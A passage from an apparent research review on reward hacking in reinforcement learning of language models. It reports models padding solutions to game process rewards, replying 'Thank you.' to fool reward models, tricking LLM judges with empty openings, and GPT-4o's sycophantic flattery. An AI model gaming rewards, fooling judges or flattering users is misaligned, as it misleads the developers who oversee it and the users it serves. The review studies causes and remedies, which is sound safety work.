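The other, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and ignores the score of the final step, which the correctness reward already covers. Suppose that three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and a final step then states the answer. The total is

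$$(0.9 - 0.4) + (0.4 - 0.8) + 0.8 = 0.9$$

The 0.4 and the 0.8 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave only the first score. If the model inserts "Step ready" before the final step, the last term becomes $(0.8 - 0.12) + 0.12$, and the total is still 0.9.

The same cancellation happens from any point in the solution, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score and for a correct final answer, but not for the number of steps that follow it.

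Clip and Delta together raised accuracy to 31.44%, compared with 30.68% for Delta alone and 30.30% for Clip alone. Rescaling the scores by a standard method only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes and fell to 12.36% after five.

Changing how the scores entered the reward was enough to stop the collapse. Using process rewards at all helped much less, since the best result was only 0.86 points above training on correctness alone.

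### Using the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also blame summing the rewards, but they argue that it gives credit to the wrong steps. Their process reward model can give negative scores, so a useless step doesn't automatically earn reward.

Their example is a solution with three planning steps followed by six steps of working, several of them wrong. When training sums the scores, each step's credit is the total from that step onwards, leaving aside the KL penalty and any baseline:

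| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step rewards are summed, training makes the planning more likely and all of the working less likely, including the two steps that scored well. A model can then improve its reward by planning without ever solving the problem.

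Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, makes the value of a solution depend on its worst step. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

As $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. The table uses $T = 1$, so the other scores also count. Every step loses probability, and the first wrong step loses the most.

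In training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the summed reward led to collapse by step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the minimum instead of the sum, the best checkpoint scored 49.3.

These runs support the view that summing the reward over steps caused the collapse, but the model hacked the reward by planning without solving the problem, rather than by repeating itself. Summing seems to favour any kind of step that scores well, which could be repetitive filler or something else.

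Using the minimum didn't end the hacking either. By step 270, the model was replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues call these answers of zero steps and saw this hack in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. They explain that the reward model scores each step without information about whether anything follows it, so a harmless opening scores well even when it is the whole answer. The minimum also doesn't reward continuing, because another step can reduce the lowest score but never raise it. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems delayed the hacking further and raised the best average to 53.3.

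Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, still add up step scores but define them differently. Their reward model estimates $h_t$, the chance that a solution goes wrong at step $t$ if it was correct until then. Each step earns $\log(1 - h_t)$, so the sum is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. Because no step's reward is positive, padding cannot raise the total.

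They report that this reward resisted hacking better than earlier process rewards and performed about as well in training as checking the answers. But the formula rules out a reply of "Thank you." only if the reward model rates an irrelevant reply as likely to be wrong.

### Splitting and merging steps

Averaging also produced padding, as the example with three steps would suggest. The process reward model in Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, is a language model that writes out a check of each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the answer. One version of their reward was

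$$0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 if not. The policy began splitting simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with single additions spread over several calculations.

Splitting an answer into more steps has little direct effect on the reward. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the step average from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only about 0.01. But Rahman and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the step average, and this division can turn a tiny difference into a strong training signal.

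Another version led to the opposite behaviour, with models putting whole solutions into a single step. Each step earned $1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues explain that one correct step earns a full point, while splitting the solution dilutes the reward.

A fully correct solution earns one point in total however many steps it has, so dilution alone doesn't favour fewer steps. The bias arises because training subtracts the average step reward, μ, from each step's reward before adding them up, which leaves a solution of $K$ steps with $1 - K\mu$ points. If μ is 0.1, a one-step solution gets 0.9 points and a five-step solution gets 0.5.

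Cheng and colleagues ran into the same bias when they subtracted an average for each step. Their model stopped using the double line breaks that separated steps and wrote each solution as one very long step.

In all these cases, the details of the reward predict whether the number of steps rises or falls. This is good evidence that the reward shapes the exploit, but most of the exploits weren't repetitive. Even the split solutions contained real calculations, though unnecessary ones.

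Two more of Rahman and colleagues' rewards had no step scores. When the reward was the verdict alone, with no format rules, models attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one they could solve. The reward model judged the added problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to near zero.

When the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of 16 sampled solutions, it eventually gave the same wrong answer every time. A reward for agreement directly favours this sameness across samples.

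### Rewards that depend on length

Length also adds up, and two projects included it in rewards for mathematical reasoning. Both used countable rewards, so they show what happens on a richer task but not with a learned reward.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a reasoning model's long solutions. When they then rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions grew until many exceeded the length limit, and accuracy fell. This happened without an explicit reward for length.

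They then made the reward depend on length, to encourage more thought on hard problems. In one setting, a correct answer earned 10 points if it was very short and 9 if it was close to the length limit. A wrong answer earned −10 if it was very short, −5 at half the limit and almost zero just below the limit. On a problem the model could not solve, writing more could therefore raise the reward by nearly 10 points.

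After enough training, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The repetition was worse when accuracy was low, as one would expect if the reward for long wrong answers caused it.

That reward explains why the answers grew longer, but not why they grew by repetition. A fresh attempt at the problem would have earned as much reward for the same length, or more if it succeeded. The third view, that training amplifies the language model's own loops, explains the repetition, because a model that loops easily can always produce more text that way.

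Yeo and colleagues reduced the repetition with an n-gram penalty. When a sequence of $N$ tokens occurs again in the text, every token in the later occurrence gets a penalty. Training with the penalty produced shorter solutions and better benchmark results.

Penalising the repeated tokens worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole text, presumably because it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused the problem. Limiting how far the penalty spread back to earlier tokens also helped. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems was 58.0% when the penalty faded by 0.1% per token, compared with 55.7% when it didn't fade.

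Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, give a counterexample to the idea that countable rewards usually cause collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking whether its answers were correct. A solution earned one point for putting its answer in a valid format, plus a length reward. The length reward rose from 0 for an empty solution to 1 at half the 3,072-token limit, then fell to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted solution could not earn a positive reward.

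Xin and colleagues report that redundancy fell sharply in the first 15 or so steps. Their main evidence is that solutions became shorter, which is only an indirect sign of less repetition. The model also repeated some phrases when it kept switching approaches on hard problems, and they suspect that it was exploiting the length reward. The trained model averaged 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for a model trained on correct answers.

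Under a reward from earlier work that gave points for correctness and kept rising with length, 52.9% of solutions hit the length limit by step 54. A reward that peaked at a certain length largely avoided this problem, which supports the view that the reward causes it.

A peak in the reward doesn't always prevent collapse. Mukherjee's reward for 20-character summaries also had one, and that model collapsed into random numbers. Both projects used GRPO with the same group size and β. One likely reason for the difference is that Xin and colleagues' target was close to the length of solutions their model could already write well, while Mukherjee's small model rarely or never wrote anything near 20 characters. Xin and colleagues' model was also larger, and its reward required a valid format.

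### Repetition without a summed reward

The most sudden collapse into repetition happened in a run that used the minimum. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with process scores at double their usual weight and a correctness reward on some of the problems. For the first 360 steps, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training stayed stable. At step 361, the program that checked answers began to accept some highly repetitive ones, including some that had reached the length limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

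Cheng and colleagues conclude that the accepted repetitive answers caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but their attempted fix leaves some doubt. They used string matching to detect repetitive answers and withheld the correctness reward from them, which helped little. They explain that the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed. The process reward model didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it.

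A summed reward cannot explain this case, because the minimum gives no credit for extra steps and a correct answer earns the same reward at any length. The collapse is more like the "Vampire Vampire Vampire" runs, in which training also gave credit to copies that had earned nothing. The language model's tendency to loop could explain why the collapse took only five updates, although the doubled process scores may also have made training less stable. Looping is a weaker explanation for the near-synonyms, which appeared after exact repetition had stopped earning the correctness reward.

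## What appears when a learned reward judges the whole answer?

Many reward models give a single score to a complete answer. Unlike a sum of step scores, this score doesn't automatically grow with each added unit, so repeating a sentence raises it only if the reward model happens to give higher scores to answers with that repetition.

Literal loops can still appear. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists a run of "JavaScript, JavaScript, JavaScript" among the signs of overoptimisation in early chat models, alongside stock phrases, hedging and excessive apologies. But most of the reported exploits read as ordinary prose. Some repeat a phrase or a topic rather than a single word, and others contain no repetition that a program could count.

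### Longer answers

Researchers have measured length more carefully than any other exploit of this kind. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO against three reward models. One was fitted to human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), another to upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and the third to synthetic preferences between chat replies (RLCD).

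To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If training had improved the answers in other ways, the reward should have risen among answers of similar length.

| Reward model | Average length before training | Average length after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
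| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the model had less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

Longer answers may of course be better answers. A panel of language models standing in for human raters preferred the trained WebGPT model to the original 58% of the time. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a countable reward,

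$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest at a target length $L$ and ignores the content. The model trained on this reward beat the original 56% of the time. On the other two datasets, the length reward did one point better than the learned one.

The panel's possible preference for long answers can't explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler and so pushed the trained model towards more descriptive answers.

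In this experiment, the learned reward acted much like a countable one, and neither produced a page of one word. The preference for length came mostly from the reward models. People preferred the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers, the correlation fell to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that much of what it had learned was to pick the longer answer.

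### Stock phrases and templates

Other reward models have favoured particular phrases. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. They trained a preference model on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then trained a chat model against it.

With too much training, the chat model became overly harsh or added boilerplate comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to hostile prompts. When a prompt asked whether white people were superior to other races, the model firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

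Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, had a different stock reply, similar to "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues think this was because Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is completely harmless. The stock phrase changed with the reward, much as the broken stories did when Wang and colleagues switched metrics. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction also seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this by reading samples rather than measuring it.

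The repeated unit can also be a template. Conjecture describes a summariser that OpenAI had overoptimised against a reward model trained on human feedback. The summariser fitted Reddit posts into one template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise". Its summaries still conveyed what each post was about. Knowing that people had judged the summaries probably wouldn't have helped anyone predict these spellings.

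### The wedding parties

A well-known story about a repeated topic has much weaker support. It comes from the same post, which Conjecture published in November 2022. The post's author heard the story from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and introduces it with "It was something like this".

In this account, OpenAI accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's continuation ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition to the wedding usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

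The post retells this without samples, counts or training settings. Christiano said that the prompts all came from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had not investigated further. This second-hand recollection of an accident illustrates how a topic could take over a model's output, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or what caused it. The correction that withdrew RLHF as the explanation for text-davinci-002 still cites the wedding parties as a case that RLHF did seem to cause, so it doesn't undermine the story.

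A better-documented comparison comes from Khalifa and colleagues, whose GPT-2 model, rewarded for very positive text, kept producing a newspaper's thank-you notice. The reward that apparently led to weddings also measured positive sentiment. The topics may have differed because a weak sentiment model is more confident about some happy texts than others, which would make the highest-scoring topic depend on that model's particular errors.

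The post suggests that the section break may be an example of power-seeking, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A simpler explanation is that fiction often uses section breaks to change the subject. Some samples would have contained a break by chance, and training would have made the model more likely to produce breaks that led to a high-scoring wedding.

### The goblin habit

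OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a repeated word in much more detail. It reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look especially alarming at the time.

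The creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instructions explained part of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training also contributed. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to outputs that contained either word.

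This comparison estimates the reward difference in the Price equation given earlier. A positive difference makes goblins more common whether the reward is higher for goblins themselves or for playful answers that happen to contain them. The second is possible under OpenAI's explanation, in which training rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded examples contained the tic.

OpenAI applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to the samples without the prompt.

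It could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI used some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

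"Goblin" is as easy to count as a full stop, but the model's habit of using the word didn't fill pages with it. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. A reward for playfulness might well raise the score of an answer with one such metaphor and lower the score of an answer with fifty. But a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't take into account that the model used the same metaphor in the previous thousand answers, so the metaphor can earn the same reward every time.

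The same reasoning applies to the stock reassurances, the summary template and the wedding parties. A reward that judges whole answers well can discourage repetition within a text without penalising sameness across samples. Even a reward that judged every answer perfectly would have this limitation, which fits the view that maximising any reward narrows a model's output.

### Two judges and a repetition score

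Judges don't always discourage repetition within a text either. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the story-writing project described in the first section, compares two ways of turning a judge's opinion into a reward. Under RaR, the judge gives each story an absolute score against a full list of criteria. The project's own method has the judge compare pairs of stories on individual criteria and adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

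| Model | Repetition score | Entropy after training, as a share of the initial value | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.51 | – | – |
| RaR | 13.58 | 0.73 | 57.5% |
| The project's own method | 7.52 | 0.93 | 73.9% |

Repetition rose by 18% with RaR and fell by 35% with the other method, although both used a judge that read whole stories. Repetition can therefore rise or fall under a learned judge.

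RaR's stories contained stray non-English tokens, including one where a length of time belonged, after the words "had covered small-town oddities for". Another model acting as judge still preferred RaR's stories to the untrained model's more often than not.

A judge that overlooks repeated wording fails to penalise it but doesn't reward it, so the paper's suggestion that models exploit such judges can't by itself explain the repetition. Something else must make the model repeat itself, plausibly the fall in entropy, as we would expect if repetition comes from the model's own loops.

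A separate test shows overoptimisation without any obvious repeated unit. The researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

The paper also gives a condition for when a judge stops helping. Take two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in their true quality and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. The average gain in quality from letting the judge choose between them is

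$$\text{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the answers always differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If training then leads the policy to stories where the judge picks it only 40% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02.

The paper proves that for a small, idealised update on pairwise rewards, the change in quality is proportional to this gap. Once the gap is negative, further training makes the stories worse. The formula therefore gives the point at which exploitation begins, but it doesn't identify the feature that misleads the judge, which could be repeated wording, an overdone plot or anything else.

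### Answers with almost nothing in them

Some exploits involve writing less. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, as the judge. For each question, the judge received a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. The policy earned one point if the judge said yes and nothing if it said no.

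The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing only the kind of opening that introduces a solution. The judge consistently marked these openings as correct.

This is the opposite of the padding that summed step scores produced. A yes was worth one point at any length, so the reward didn't favour short responses over long ones. The policy may have settled on the openings because they were easy to find. Ordinary solutions often start that way, so it only had to learn to stop there. GPT-2 seems to go through a similar stage in the full-stop exercise, when it turns to abbreviations it could already produce. The starting model would have been very unlikely to stop after the opening, which would also help explain the surge in KL.

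Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten nearly empty responses on five sets of questions. Two large open models accepted a response containing only an opening in roughly 60–90% of cases, and GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark in up to 35%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 did much better, accepting fewer than 1% of the responses on average on a set of questions from many subjects. Larger judges were often easier to fool, and having the judge reason before deciding didn't reliably help.

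The researchers fixed most of the problem by adding the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions to the judge's training data, labelled as wrong. Judges trained with the extra data accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were not among the added sentences. This supports the view that the reward caused the problem, but the researchers knew what to fix only because training a policy had already exposed the flaw.

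### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, has no surface feature to count. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, then withdrew it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert cites a case where the model replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

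OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Lambert puts more of the blame on the ratings, arguing that they overpowered the main rewards, and suspects that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve.

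A sycophantic model uses different words to encourage an angry user and to agree with a doubtful one, but both answers follow the user's opinion. A loop detector like the one in *ReasonXL* would miss this pattern, and so would a measure of how similar the answers are.

The update also passed OpenAI's usual tests. Lambert notes that its benchmark results looked good and that users in a trial comparison preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some of the people judging the model may have enjoyed the flattery, which would make this failure less obvious than a page of full stops.

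Sycophancy resembles reward-seeking in that the answer depends on what someone would approve of. In sycophancy, that person is the user, and the model doesn't need beliefs about how a grader will score the answer. Training could produce sycophancy simply by strengthening agreeable answers, just as it strengthened full stops.

### Whether the full-stop exercise could have predicted these exploits

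The exercise lets us predict that training will make a model produce more of the texts that the reward scores highly, out of those it can already produce. It is much less useful for finding out which texts those are. Anyone who reads the code for the full-stop reward can work out the highest-scoring text before training begins. A learned reward's scoring rule is spread across its weights, so its developers may know only what they intended it to score highly.

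Length was the easiest feature to predict, because it is countable and people often prefer fuller answers. Even so, Singhal and colleagues say earlier researchers noticed answers growing longer and largely dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. Someone familiar with the exercise might also have expected a reward for playfulness to produce a verbal tic, but would have had no reason to expect goblins rather than puns or pirates.

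Testing the reward directly would have been more useful than reasoning from the exercise. Developers can measure the correlation between scores and length before training, and they can test a judge on empty answers in a few minutes. To look for verbal tics, they could compare the average scores of answers with and without each common word, as OpenAI did for two words it already suspected. Some of the thousands of words would stand out by chance, so developers would need to check the strongest candidates on new answers.

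Sycophancy is harder to find this way. The test would need pairs of equally good answers in which only one agrees with the user, and developers would be unlikely to write such pairs unless they already suspected sycophancy. Tests on ordinary answers can also miss features that become common only during training. The summariser's "thoghtwise" would probably not have appeared in any sample that OpenAI could have checked before training.

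## Do the remedies for repetition work on learned rewards?

The full-stop exercise suggests two remedies, a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty for repetition. With learned rewards, the KL penalty mostly limits how far the exploitation goes, and the repetition penalty stops only exploits that involve repetitive text.

### GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier

In 2025, a programmer inspired by the ARENA exercise replaced the full-stop count with a learned reward. GPT-2 continued the words "This movie was really", and a classifier trained on film reviews scored each text by how likely it was to be negative. The programmer tried several KL coefficients. (They multiply the average drift per token, so they aren't comparable with the values of β given earlier.)

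With a coefficient of 2.5, the average reward rose by only about 0.1 in 200 rounds of training. With a coefficient of 1.0 and a larger bonus for varied token choices, it rose by about 0.65. These extracts come from high-scoring samples late in training:

| KL coefficient | Extract | Score of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "I just wish there was a way to change your opinion." | 0.996 |
| 0.75 | "It's a terrible movie. It's horrible. I love it" | 0.974 |
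| 0.5 | "But it's also a terrible movie with bad dialogue and awful plot." | 0.996 |

The programmer judged 0.5 and 0.75 too loose, because the model was piling up words like "bad", "awful" and "terrible" instead of writing a coherent review. This is a much milder form of what happens in the full-stop exercise. One likely reason is that the classifier's score can't exceed 1, so another "awful" adds almost nothing to a text that already scores 0.996. The comparison is rough, since the runs also differed in other settings and the samples are few.

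Earlier runs, which rewarded positive reviews, did collapse into loops. One sample made up of "good one good to good" and similar strings scored 0.95. These runs assigned credit differently, using generalised advantage estimation, which takes several later tokens into account. The programmer blames that method for amplifying the reward until the value estimates exploded, so the loops are little evidence about the effect of the KL coefficient.

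They do show that a learned reward can give a high score to a loop. The original GPT-2 gave the "good" string a log-probability of about −112, compared with −216 and −258 for two jumbles of "BAD", "loved" and "Kyle" from another collapsed run. If both policies were equally sure of their output, the KL penalty would be much smaller for the loop, as the earlier example would suggest.

### Overoptimisation curves

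Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much drift from the starting model is useful. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

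The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5. The gold score has then risen by 1 point at 1 nat of KL and by 1.36 points at the peak, which comes at 7.4 nats. By 25 nats the gain has shrunk to 0.98, and by 55 nats it has gone.

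For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the formula was $d\,(a - b\,d)$, with its own constants. The researchers chose this formula after trying values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data raised the peak in both settings.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy stopped drifting sooner, much as if they had ended training early, but the gold score at any given drift was the same. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak, but developers have to know where the peak is. In the full-stop exercise, developers can see when the text becomes unreadable, but with a learned reward, the answers may get worse without looking broken.

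Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the peak to the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the KL budget, the most drift that developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more drift brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ did nearly as well. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and didn't train a policy.

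On this account, collecting 500 times as much data raises the useful KL budget by only $\ln 500$, or about 6.2 nats. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6, close to the 12.8 nats that a loop of 50 copies required in the earlier invented example. A KL budget limits how far a policy drifts but not in which direction, so a budget that makes full use of the data could also allow a loop if the reward model overrated one.

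### When a tiny drift is enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty offers no protection against some kinds of reward error. They treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the reference model writes answers for which this error is very large. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$, as $1/x^3$ does, and light-tailed otherwise.

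Suppose that ordinary answers score 0 on average, and that for every large score $t$ there is a worthless answer to which the reward model mistakenly gives $t$ points. The policy writes this answer a fraction $10/t$ of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. Its average reward rises by 10 points whatever $t$ is. If the reference model writes the answer with probability $q$ and the policy with probability $\alpha$, the KL divergence is about $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$. The table gives exact values for a heavy tail, with $q = 1/t^3$, and a light one, with $q = e^{-t}$:

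| Score of the worthless answer | How often the policy writes it | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy in the third row gains 10 points with a drift of only 0.02 nats. The penalty is 0.02 points at β = 1 and only 2 points at β = 100. If the policy chose an even more overrated answer, its gain would outweigh the penalty at an even larger β. The average quality has hardly changed, because 999 of every 1,000 answers are the same as before training. With a light tail, the same gain always requires a drift of about 10 nats.

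This hack would be harder to notice than a page of full stops. A developer might read a few hundred answers without seeing it, and the measured KL would look reassuringly small.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion, as in the third row, would almost never appear among the training samples. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scores too highly. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

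Light tails aren't enough for safety either. The score in the sentiment runs was capped at 1, so it couldn't have a heavy tail, but GPT-2 still exploited it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. That conflicts with the falling gold scores described above. They explain the conflict by arguing that error and quality aren't independent, because the answers a reward model overrates tend to be bad.

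Loops fall in between. In the invented example, each additional copy of the word had a probability of 0.99, so the chance of a loop falls exponentially with its length, but very slowly. If the probability kept rising towards 1 instead of levelling off, the lengths could become heavy-tailed, and an additive reward with no length limit would have the weakness the theorem describes.

### Training without a KL penalty

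Many developers have since dropped the penalty, although it remains the most common restraint when the reward is a model of human preferences, according to Lambert's book. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that developers of reasoning models often removed it to help the models learn. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained without it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

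Lambert's group measured the trade-off while training TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out (β = 0). Lambert adds that restraints are returning in another form as models take on long tasks with tools. These limit how far the policy being updated drifts from the policy that generated the samples. The two can diverge when they run on separate software.

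Most of this training uses programs that check answers, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. The recipes' success is therefore weak evidence that developers can safely drop the penalty when a reward model scores the answers.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model stays more accurate when training settles in a flat region, where small changes to the policy's weights make little difference to the reward. Its method penalises large gradients to steer training towards such regions. The paper reports that this worked better than a KL penalty in three settings: human preferences, mathematics with rule-based rewards, and mathematics with a language model as judge. In the last setting, it reports that the method also prevented the policy from hacking the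 judge.

### Charging for repeated phrases

Developers can still penalise repetition directly without a reference model. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) tried this in *HAPO*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems concisely. Their basic reward was one point for a correct answer, adjusted for length, with a bonus for beating the shortest correct solution so far. In one experiment they also subtracted the share of the answer's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token sequences, so an answer with 40% of its tokens in such sequences lost 0.4 points.

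| Benchmark | Accuracy without the charge | Accuracy with it | Tokens without the charge | Tokens with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
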